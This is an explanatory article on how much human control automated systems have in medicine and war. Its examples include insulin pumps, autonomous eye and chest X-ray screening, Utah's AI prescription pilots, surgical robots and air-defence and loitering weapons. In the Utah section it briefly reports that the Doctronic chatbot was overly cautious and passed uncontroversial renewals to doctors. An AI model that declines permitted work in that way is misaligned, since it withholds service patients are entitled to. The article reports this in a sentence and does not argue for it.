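# How much human involvement automated systems should have in medicine and war

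## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "fully automated" mean?

Human oversight of an automated system means that people approve, supervise or limit what it does. Machines in medicine and war already read scans, adjust drug doses, pick out aircraft on radar and shoot down incoming rockets. Some of these machines act only after a person approves, others act while a person watches, and a few act with nobody able to stop them. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers describe these differences by saying that a human is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop".

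The loop metaphor comes from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Any machine that acts on its surroundings repeats some version of this cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer who argues against the whole vocabulary, cites a 1965 review for NASA in which M.J. Pedelty sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The third category, on the loop, came later, once machines could run the cycle by themselves while a person watched.

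### What happens if the person does nothing?

The three main arrangements differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, the machine acts, and the person has allowed it to, since they were watching and could have stopped it. In a fully automated system (human out of the loop), the machine acts and nobody can intervene in the individual decision.

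Writers on weapons and on medical devices define these terms in much the same way. Scharre's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* distinguishes machines that stop for human input, machines that a person monitors and can interrupt, and machines that people cannot interfere with. Koen Cobbaert, writing on medical devices in the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Artificial Intelligence*, calls these categories direct control, supervisory control and no control. He counts a device as uncontrolled if the user cannot intervene "in a timely fashion", so someone who cannot reach the stop button in time is not on the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly classes a weapon as fully autonomous when its supervisor's role is too limited to matter.

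Official military language divides these systems differently. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, after somebody has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more human input. As Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, that definition covers weapons with a human supervisor as well as weapons without one. "Autonomous" in a military document therefore does not mean the human is out of the loop.

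Defibrillators illustrate all three arrangements in one medical task. They give an electric shock to a heart whose rhythm is so disordered that it no longer pumps blood. Railway stations and offices keep portable models for untrained bystanders to use. The rescuer sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and software reads the heart's electrical activity to determine whether a shock could help.

When a semi-automatic defibrillator detects a heart rhythm that needs a shock, a recorded voice tells the rescuer to stand clear and press a button. If the rescuer doesn't press it, the patient gets no shock. A fully automatic model analyses the rhythm in the same way but has no shock button. It gives a warning and then delivers the shock, leaving the rescuer a few seconds to pull a bystander's hand away or switch the unit off. Despite the product's name, the rescuer is still on the loop, but only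 just. An implanted defibrillator is the most automated of the three. It sits under the skin with a wire running to the heart, and when it detects a dangerous rhythm it shocks the heart without anyone's approval, usually with nobody present who could prevent it.

The reasons for these designs differ too. A rescuer with a button can check that nobody is touching the patient before pressing it, but a frightened rescuer may hesitate, and a person whose heart fails at night may have no rescuer. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, give similar engineering reasons for aircraft and spacecraft. They think approval in advance suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, while supervision suits decisions that come too fast for a person to make each one. Full automation, they think, may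 suit a craft that cannot keep in regular contact with its operator.

### Human-aided systems and humans at a distance

Two further terms have no settled definition. *Human-aided*, as used here, means that the machine does the task and calls on a person for the cases it cannot handle. The rule for sorting the cases is called a deferral rule. If the person does nothing, the machine still finishes the cases it keeps, but the others wait, so the result of the do-nothing test is split. According to RAPS, some makers of medical devices that use machine learning build them this way, requiring a person to take control when the software is less confident of its decision.

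Confusingly, computer scientists often call this arrangement "human in the loop". Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, use that label for a system in which the machine controls the decision and may request specific help from people. They contrast it with a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury. Software suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes, and the physician may change the prescription or keep it because the patient is in acute pain. They call this "AI in the loop", but the more common name is decision support, which means software that ranks, flags or recommends and formally leaves the decision to a person. "Human in the loop" can therefore mean either that a doctor decides with advice from software or that software decides with help from a doctor.

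*Human at a distance* means that a person is in charge but removed from the act, in space or in time. Distance in space is remote operation, which is compatible with any of the three main arrangements. A drone's crew, for example, may sit on another continent and still command every shot. Distance in time means that people set limits beforehand or audit the results afterwards. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that soldiers can keep control of a weapon that nobody supervises in action if they fix its targeting parameters and operational constraints in advance. In medicine, Cobbaert gives the example of an eye surgery robot, which may be safer with the user out of the loop because of human limits. Supervision then consists of continuous oversight and periodic review of outcomes for individual patients or groups of patients. A cardiologist both programmes the heart rate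 at which an implanted defibrillator should intervene and later reads its stored recordings to see whether its shocks were justified.

### Why one label per system is too coarse

A semi-automatic defibrillator has a person in the loop for giving a shock but is fully automated for withholding one. On a typical model, the button does nothing unless the software has detected a rhythm that a shock can treat, and a rescuer who disagrees cannot overrule it. The same device therefore needs two labels, and Scharre considers it "meaningless" to call any machine autonomous without naming the function. The label can also depend on the machine's setting or model. The American Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems have one mode in which an operator approves each engagement and another in which they fire at whatever meets their criteria unless somebody stops them. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that circles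 over a wide area and dives into enemy radars, selects its own targets. Its successor, the Harop, has a person in the loop for that choice, as Scharre reported in a second article for Just Security.

Engineers have long wanted a finer scale. The best known comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It has ten levels, which later authors usually shorten to something like this:

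| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The computer acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The computer acts |
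| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if its program so determines | The computer acts |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The computer acts |

If the person does nothing, the system holds back at level 5 but acts at level 6, so the border between in the loop and on the loop lies between these levels. From level 7 upwards the person can no longer veto an individual act, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person gets to know. Separating control from information helps clear up a confusion that *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces through the literature. A colleague who promises to keep someone "in the loop" is promising information, whereas an engineer's control loop also carries instructions. A doctor who receives a report of every dose a pump has given is in the loop in the colleague's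 sense but may have no control over the doses.

A single scale gives the whole system one level of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead split a task into four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The table below applies these functions to the semi-automatic defibrillator and to a fighter pilot's long-range missile shot, as Scharre describes it.

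| Function | Semi-automatic defibrillator | Air-to-air missile beyond visual range |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The rescuer finds the patient unresponsive and attaches the pads; the device records the heart's activity | Radar detects the aircraft; the pilot cannot see them, even on a screen |
| Analysing it | The software classifies the rhythm | A computer identifies possible targets; the pilot adds altitude, speed, identification signals and a sense of the overall situation |
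| Deciding | The software determines whether a shock is warranted | The pilot chooses which aircraft or group to attack |
| Acting | The rescuer presses the button | The pilot launches; the missile then steers itself and cannot be recalled |

Both systems have a human in the loop, but the two people do nearly opposite jobs. The pilot makes the choice and leaves most of its execution to a machine, while the rescuer takes a last look at the scene and carries out a choice the machine has made. The pilot still has less control than it first appears, because a computer has already selected and interpreted the data behind the decision. Automating these first two functions can therefore shape a decision that a human formally makes.

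### Which loop?

People can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about its label. Principles into Practice's *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a British training card made with the defence ministry's research laboratory, gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile in service since 1991. It is correct to say that the pilot is in the loop if the loop is the decision to launch, and also correct to say that the pilot is out of it if the loop is the missile's guidance to the target.

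Whether a system counts as in the loop, on the loop or fully automated often depends on the timescale considered. Suppose a hospital lets software clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist reading them. For a single scan, the system is fully automated. Over a shift, a radiologist who watches the results and can switch the software off is on the loop. Over the system's life, people are involved throughout, since they chose it, set its threshold and audit its errors. A weapon can likewise be judged over a single shot, a mission or its whole life from design to retirement. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) use the longest timescale in *Let Me Take Over*, arguing that every stage of development and deployment consists of human decisions.

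DiNapoli cites the American jurist James Baker, who holds that a human is always in the loop because a human wrote the code and chose to deploy the machine. Used this broadly, "in the loop" excludes no system. DiNapoli also cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, who regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of the loop. The two could disagree about whether the same drone has a human in the loop without either being mistaken, because they define the phrase differently. Under Baker's definition, an official could truthfully promise a human in the loop even if nobody sees the system's individual decisions.

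DiNapoli would therefore stop using the loop to judge military AI. A commentary in War on the Rocks also suggests it may be time to drop the term for autonomous weapons, because it falsely implies continuous human oversight. This criticism is fair when the phrase is used alone. But there is a real difference between a machine that waits for a human and one that doesn't, and the phrase can still describe it if the speaker specifies the function and timescale. The three definitions given earlier refer to the narrowest loop, which covers a single decision, such as one about a shot, a scan or a dose.

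### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

Even a precise label doesn't specify how much judgement the person exercises. Someone who weighs each target and someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on are equally in the loop. To exclude the second case, the British organisation Article 36 called for a rule of international law requiring "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase appears in Article 36's *Killer Robots*, published in April 2013, although DiNapoli dates its use as a principle for international regulation to a 2014 briefing paper.

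The phrase "meaningful human control" spread faster than agreement about what it meant. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks". That left unclear whether the control applied to the weapon, its critical functions or each attack, and "in the loop" is ambiguous in the same way. Roff and Moyes (2016) accepted that "meaningful" served mainly to signal that the concept still needed a definition. DiNapoli compares four proposals from 2014 to 2017, three of which require that a person be able to intervene. The fourth, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, instead requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators. DiNapoli prefers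 this looser approach because many states already use weapons that would fail the stricter one.

The United States has repeatedly rejected the term "meaningful human control", and its directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Meaningful human control requires a person's involvement to be informed and effective, and in most versions the person must still be able to step in. Under the US standard, commanders and operators must exercise as much judgment as suits the weapon and the situation, but they may exercise all of it before the weapon is launched.

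For each task, the choice among these arrangements depends on cost, law, ethics, doctrine (what an armed force or profession formally teaches about how to do the work) and organisational culture (unwritten habits and loyalties).

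## What do machines already decide in medicine?

### Insulin doses and eye tests

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear a machine that adjusts their insulin every few minutes without anyone's approval. Their bodies make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and too much can make a person unconscious within hours. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures sugar, an algorithm predicts how the level will change, and a pump raises, lowers or stops the flow of insulin. A system that repeats this every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day.

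The wearer is on the loop while awake, because they can override the pump or switch it off. While they sleep, dosing is fully automated unless an alarm wakes somebody. A doctor and the wearer still choose the algorithm's starting settings, and in most systems the wearer has to tell the pump about meals, because injected insulin works too slowly for an algorithm to catch up once blood sugar has risen. Engineers also limit what the algorithm may do alone, since a pump can withhold insulin but can't remove what it has already given. Control-IQ, an algorithm from the American manufacturer Tandem, gives an automatic correction dose at most once an hour, and then only 60% of the amount it calculates.

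*Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of this algorithm with 168 people aged 14 and over. Those who used it had blood sugar within the target range 71% of the time, up from 61% before the trial. A comparison group, who had a sensor and a pump but no automatic link between them, stayed at 59%. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day.

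Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices anything, so doctors recommend regular eye tests. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary doctor's office do the test. A member of staff photographs both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in twelve months. No specialist looks at the photographs first. The doctor can still refer a patient whom the software has cleared, but has no second reading of the photographs to go by. The software decides only whether the patient has more than mild diabetic eye disease. It doesn't look for other eye diseases or choose a treatment.

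The trial behind it was *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018), by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The trial enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics and compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre, which had more detailed images. The software caught 87.2% of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). It missed about one diseased patient in eight and sent about one in eleven of the others to a specialist unnecessarily.

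In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result that no clinician had to interpret. The agency has since cleared competitors, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. Since 2021, American doctors have had a billing code for eye tests read by software alone.

### Normal chest X-rays

A chest X-ray can show dozens of diseases, so software that clears one has to rule out far more than an eye test does. Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, nevertheless obtained the first CE mark (the certificate a device needs for sale in Europe) for software that reports normal X-rays on its own. The software passes all other scans to a radiologist. The decision on each cleared scan is fully automated, although the worklist as a whole is human-aided.

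Software that reports normal chest X-rays on its own is attractive in Britain because radiologists are scarce. The country has about 30% fewer than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. These figures come from *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), which reviews whether Britain could adopt such software. British rules currently forbid it because a human must sign each report. In the workflow the paper proposes, the doctor who ordered the scan could still ask a radiologist to read it.

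How much work the software saves depends on a threshold. It gives each scan a score for how likely an abnormality is, and clears those that score below a chosen value. Lowering that value makes the software more cautious. It then misses fewer diseased patients, but it also sends more healthy ones to the radiologist. Nash and colleagues report that studies have reached sensitivities above 99% this way, with specificities of only 28% to 67%. The share of scans that leaves the human worklist is:

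(specificity × share of scans that are normal) + ((1 − sensitivity) × share that are abnormal)

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 700 are normal, and sets its software to a sensitivity of 99%, so that it mistakenly clears 3 of the 300 abnormal scans. With a specificity of 28%, the software also clears 196 normal scans, and radiologists must read the other 801, most of which are normal. With a specificity of 67%, it clears 469 normal scans and leaves 528 to read. Software that is safe enough to work alone may therefore still leave radiologists with half the work or more.

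*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies of such software. The table shows six of them, with shares and errors calculated from the review's counts.

| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of all scans cleared | Abnormal scans cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 99.1% | 28.0% | 8.5% | 10 of 1,100 |
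| English hospital trust | 99.4% | 78.7% | 39.3% | 3 of 500 |
| South Korean health screening | 97.2% | 47.9% | 42.9% | 18 of 650 |
| Dutch hospitals | 92.0% | 60.0% | 53.0% | 18 of 225 |
| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 96.2% | 72.5% | 71.5% | 749 of 19,632 |
| Several sites in India | 66.7% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 1,011 of 3,033 |

The Indian software removed nearly all the work but missed a third of the abnormal scans. The Danish software missed fewer than one in a hundred but removed little work, partly because most of the patients in that sample were ill. Vasilev and colleagues give the Danish share as 28%, but that is the share of normal scans cleared, not of all scans. The same software would clear far more scans in a screening programme, where most people are healthy, than in a hospital.

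Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion requires. Only two of the eleven studies followed scans as they came in, and the reviewers judged five to have a high risk of bias. The most impressive result comes from a study led by the review's first author, in which software sorted 575,549 Russian screening X-rays, cleared 54.8% of them and supposedly raised no false alarms, a specificity of 100%. That would mean that about 45% of the people screened had an abnormality, although the review puts the usual figure at 1% to 20%. The calculation probably counted as abnormal every scan that the software did not clear. The reported specificity is not credible, though the study may still show that the software missed few abnormalities.

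Even a perfect score would not settle what counts as "normal". Studies differ over whether to include minor or long-standing changes, and Nash and colleagues point out that a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. Software that reads only the image would lack this history, which a radiologist can get from the request form. Hospitals would also lose their usual way of finding errors, comparing one radiologist's report with another's. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random selection of the cleared scans. This would also keep them in practice at recognising a normal chest, which trainees find hard to learn from a worklist of abnormal ones.

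### Prescriptions in Utah

The American state of Utah plans to handle prescription renewals under several arrangements in turn. In January 2026 it waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, a health technology company, could use an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions. In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce called this the country's first state-approved programme of its kind.

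*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report (Perrone, 2026), describes a chatbot that can renew prescriptions. The patient starts on a special website, which must disclose that they are dealing with generative AI. They confirm their identity, and the chatbot asks about their medicines and medical history. It then checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor who works for Doctronic's telehealth service.

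The chatbot may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Patients and pharmacists can always ask for a doctor. According to Perrone, the list of eligible medicines had 190 entries. The programme has removed several because of safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats.

In October 2026 Utah added three more pilots. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne pilot gives the machine a larger decision than Doctronic's pilot does, because the machine starts a treatment that no doctor has already chosen for the patient. An adult patient fills in a questionnaire in Nolla Health's app and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to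 15 minutes the software produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription.

Both companies start by requiring a doctor's approval and then loosen that requirement. The acne stages below are the company's own account, reported in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The Doctronic stages come from the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), except for the number of patients, which comes from Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company.

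| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions | If the doctor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients: a doctor approves each renewal before the pharmacy receives it | First 100 patients, at least four weeks: two doctors independently approve each prescription | No prescription |
| 2 | A doctor reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it | Up to 500 patients, at least eight weeks: a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The prescription goes out |
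| 3 | Doctors review a random sample | Doctors review 10% each month, and every case with a side effect or a transfer to a doctor | The prescription goes out |

A human is in the loop only in the first stage. From the second stage onwards, doctors supervise after the fact, and a patient may have begun taking the medicine before they see the prescription. Both plans always keep some review, but in the third stage the decision is fully automated for a patient who is outside the sample and whose case raises no alarm.

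In a letter dated 20 April and signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's programme immediately. The members objected that they had heard of the programme only after it went live. They also argued that no refill is routine, because each one requires somebody to consider the dose, side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that blood thinners, for example, become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) added that the chatbot cannot measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a medicine for high blood pressure.

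The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day to suspend the pilot. It replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that the chatbot asks about the things the board had listed, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety targets. This answers the call for an immediate suspension better than it answers the board's main worry, because the safety of stage one depends on a doctor's review and the board feared what would happen without it.

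The evidence so far is thin. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* summarises the two monthly reports the state had received from the company about three months after the launch. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the chatbot and a doctor had disagreed, the company rated the risk to the patient as none, minor, or minor to moderate. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thought harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence yet of any benefit. Zach Boyd, who heads the state's AI office, later told Perrone that the chatbot had been overly cautious and often passed uncontroversial cases to doctors.

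Doctronic says its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). The company's one published study, of 500 telehealth consultations, found that the system's diagnoses matched doctors' diagnoses in 80% of cases. Neither figure measures how well the system handles renewals, where the difficulty is noticing that a medicine no longer suits the patient.

Nolla must reach 95% agreement with doctors, have no serious adverse events and obtain the state's written approval before each new stage. These targets are clearer than anything Utah has published for Doctronic, but small patient numbers limit what meeting them can prove. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if no serious event occurs among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The case for letting the software prescribe therefore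 depends mostly on the company's other argument, that acne treatment is well understood and carries little risk.

Doctors were still reviewing every Doctronic order in July 2026, the latest date for which the pilot's stage is on record, and the company expected to automate renewals fully soon. The pilot was still running on 1 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a blog post about a law that Utah's AI office had drafted the week before. The draft would count a review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician judges the specific output before it reaches the patient and can change or reject it. It would not count checking a sample, checking afterwards, or letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it. By the state's proposed standard, both pilots lose meaningful review at stage two.

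### Advice to doctors

Most medical AI still leaves the decision to a doctor. In radiology, software outlines a suspicious spot on a scan, measures a tumour or looks for signs of a stroke, and the radiologist makes the diagnosis. Some programs also move urgent scans to the top of the list without anyone approving the new order, so even software meant to support a doctor's decisions can decide which patients wait.

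Japanese lung cancer screening shows how much software could do while a person still makes the final decision. Two doctors normally read each X-ray, at least one of them an expert. Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, tested whether software could replace the first doctor. They ran three programs on 1,847 past X-rays that the two-doctor system had flagged for suspected cancer. The programs found 62.5% to 77.3% of the suspicious spots, compared with 59.3% for the doctors who had read the X-rays first. The programs found more even though the doctors could often look at a patient's earlier X-rays, which the software did not have.

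The software also raised many more false alarms. Among healthy people it marked 65 to 147 spots per 1,000 scans, where the first readers had marked 2. The expert would have to dismiss all of these, and Yoshida and colleagues did not test how well or how fast experts do so. They also treated the expert second reader's opinion as the right answer, so the study cannot show how many of the spots were cancer, or whether the software would find cancers that the expert misses. The authors' affiliations include the company that makes all three programs. Researchers have run trials of a similar replacement of one reader in live breast screening programmes.

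In consultations, the software usually works from text. It may draft the doctor's notes, list possible diagnoses or warn about a drug interaction. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a system used at clinics in Nairobi. As the clinician fills in the patient's record, a language model checks each part and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means it has found no concern, and yellow offers advice that the clinician may ignore. Red means the clinician must read the advice before going on, but doesn't have to follow it. The software can't order tests or prescribe medicines.

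### Surgery

Surgical robots are less autonomous than they look. With the da Vinci, the best-known model, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient and moves two hand controls. The robot's instruments copy these movements on a smaller scale and stay still if the surgeon does nothing.

The console can also be much farther away. In September 2001 the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux, in New York, removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. In June 2025 Vipul Patel, in Florida, operated on the prostate of a patient in Angola. A remote surgeon makes the same decisions as one in the room, but sees the result of each movement slightly late and depends on a connection that may fail. A local team therefore stands by to take over.

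Some robots carry out parts of an operation themselves. In certain knee replacements, the surgeon plans the cuts on a scan, and a robot mills the bone to that plan while the surgeon holds a stop button. The surgeon makes the main decision in advance and is on the loop while the robot cuts. Bone suits this method because it is rigid and stays where the scan showed it, whereas soft tissue shifts, stretches and bleeds.

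In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded the 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023 on a scale from 1, where the robot only assists, to 5, where it operates alone. They placed 86% at level 1 and none at level 4 or 5. Another 6% were at level 3, where the robot can propose a plan and carry it out once a surgeon approves it.

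Laboratory robots have gone further. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot on recordings of people performing the stage of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts a duct and an artery. The robot then completed all 17 steps of that stage on eight pig gallbladders not used in its training, correcting its own mistakes without human help. The organs came from dead animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing, and cutting the wrong vessel could not harm a patient.

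## What do machines already decide in war?

Armed forces handed some decisions to machines earlier than hospitals did. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists weapons that have been in service for decades and can select and attack targets without a person firing each shot: the Phalanx gun, the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, and munitions like the Harpy. With most other weapons, a person still chooses the target, but software increasingly does the preparatory work.

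| Kind of system | Who selects the target | Who releases the weapon | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence, set to wait | Software proposes, an operator approves | The operator | The operator, by not approving |
| Air defence, set to automatic | Software, by rules people set beforehand | Software | The operator, if there is time |
| Munition that hunts for enemy radars | Software, within an area a person chose | A person launches it, and software starts the dive | Nobody after launch |
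| Attack drone with an automatic final approach | The pilot | The pilot | The pilot, until the radio link fails |
| Remotely piloted aircraft | The crew and their commanders | The crew | The crew, even for part of the missile's flight |
| Targeting software | Software proposes, officers approve | Aircrews or ships' crews | Officers, before the strike |

### Defences against missiles and rockets

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. It can fire 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute, autonomously or under manual command, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS*. The mount searches for targets, assesses whether they are a threat, tracks them, shoots, and checks whether it has destroyed them. In manual mode, it does everything up to the shot and then waits for an operator's command. In automatic mode, it fires at anything whose speed and course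 match those of an incoming missile, unless the operator stops it.

The US Navy wanted such a gun because missiles had begun to sink ships. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-made missiles, and other navies realised that they had little to stop one. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, an early version of the gun in automatic control ranked the first six threats it detected at about 9,100 metres and opened fire at about 3,600. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, just below the speed of sound, is about 30 seconds from the ship at the first distance and 12 seconds at the second. At two and a half times the speed of sound, the crew would have 11 seconds and 4 seconds. An operator who had to notice the missile, identify it and approve the shot could easily use up all of that time. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their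 weapons, describes guns of this type as built to respond faster than humans can.

A defence that waits for a person can also fail if the person never acts. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby and did not fire.

Later versions of Phalanx give the operator more to do. According to *Last line of defense*, a description by the manufacturer, RTX, one version added an infrared camera and control stations so that operators can identify a target by sight before engaging it. The Navy uses this version against helicopters and fast boats as well as missiles. Helicopters and boats are slower than missiles, so operators have time to look, and they are easier to confuse with harmless traffic.

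Aegis uses long-range radar and missiles to protect a much larger area than Phalanx does. Its crew writes rules in advance, called doctrine statements, that define what the system may attack by speed, altitude, heading, position and response to an identification signal. The computer applies these rules whether an operator approves each launch or the system is in its automatic mode, called auto-special. The crew can also block all launches with a key-operated switch. In auto-special, people therefore control the system both by setting limits beforehand and by supervising it during the fight.

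Sailors aboard an Aegis ship can see a mistake as it happens and turn the system off before the next launch. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre disagrees with some officers who conclude from Aegis that full automation is nothing new. He argues that Aegis would be comparable only if a crew switched the ship to auto-special, pointed it at enemy territory and then all got off, which nobody has done.

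Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets and shells. Its radar tracks a rocket after launch, and a computer predicts where it will land. If the rocket is heading for open ground, the system lets it fall and saves the interceptor. If it is heading for a town, the system prepares a launch, which an operator can approve. Israeli towns closest to Gaza get about 15 seconds' warning. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* notes that Iron Dome also has a completely autonomous defensive mode. Even when an operator approves each launch, a wrong prediction by the software could leave a town undefended.

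At least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire automatically under human supervision. According to *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, these weapons have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than newer autonomous weapons. One likely reason is that they usually target projectiles, which carry no people. But they can still kill people when a crew or a computer misidentifies an aircraft, as happened with the American cruiser Vincennes in 1988 and with Patriot batteries in 2003. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of such accidents, finds that automation has moved air-defence operators from active control to passive supervision.

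### Munitions that search for a target

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and can circle over an area before it attacks. Many models send video to an operator, who picks the target. The Harpy instead finds its own target by comparing radar signals with a stored list. The person who launches it chooses the area, the time and the class of target, but doesn't need to know that any particular radar is there.

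Ordinary radar-homing missiles also steer themselves to the source of a signal, but they stay in the air for only a few minutes, so a pilot would waste one by firing it without a specific radar in mind. A Harpy can search for more than two hours. During that time an enemy may move a radar next to a hospital, and the person who launched the Harpy cannot take this into account. The Harpy's choice of target is fully automated, and people control it only through the decisions they make before launch.

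A munition that targets only air-defence radars is unlikely to mistake a school bus for one, because a bus doesn't emit radar signals. Recognising a fighter or a truck on video is much harder, and there is only weak evidence that munitions have done it on their own in combat. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions, used against retreating forces in 2020, could attack without a data link to their operator. The panel did not document an attack in which the munition chose its own target, and the manufacturer said that an operator always chooses the target.

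Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes 24 models using open sources, including manufacturers' brochures, factsheets and press releases. Manufacturers may exaggerate what a munition can do, and their brochures can't show which functions troops switch on.

### Drones in Ukraine that finish the attack alone

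Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a pilot a few kilometres away, who wears video goggles and steers by radio. The radio link is weakest near the target, where vehicles and trenches often have jammers, and hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. A drone that loses the signal two hundred metres from a tank usually misses.

Terminal guidance automates that last stretch. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and marks it on the screen. Software then compares each new image with the last, keeps the marked object in the centre and steers towards it. The pilot can still break off the attack while the link holds, but if it fails, the drone continues by itself. The pilot has already decided what to attack and when to commit, so a human is in the loop for the choice of target even when the final approach is fully automated. Unlike the fighter pilot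 with a long-range missile, the drone pilot has normally seen the target.

The most widely cited figures on hit rates come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In March 2025 she reported that automatic guidance raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the middle of each range, a unit would need about seven ordinary drones for one successful attack, but only one or two guided ones.

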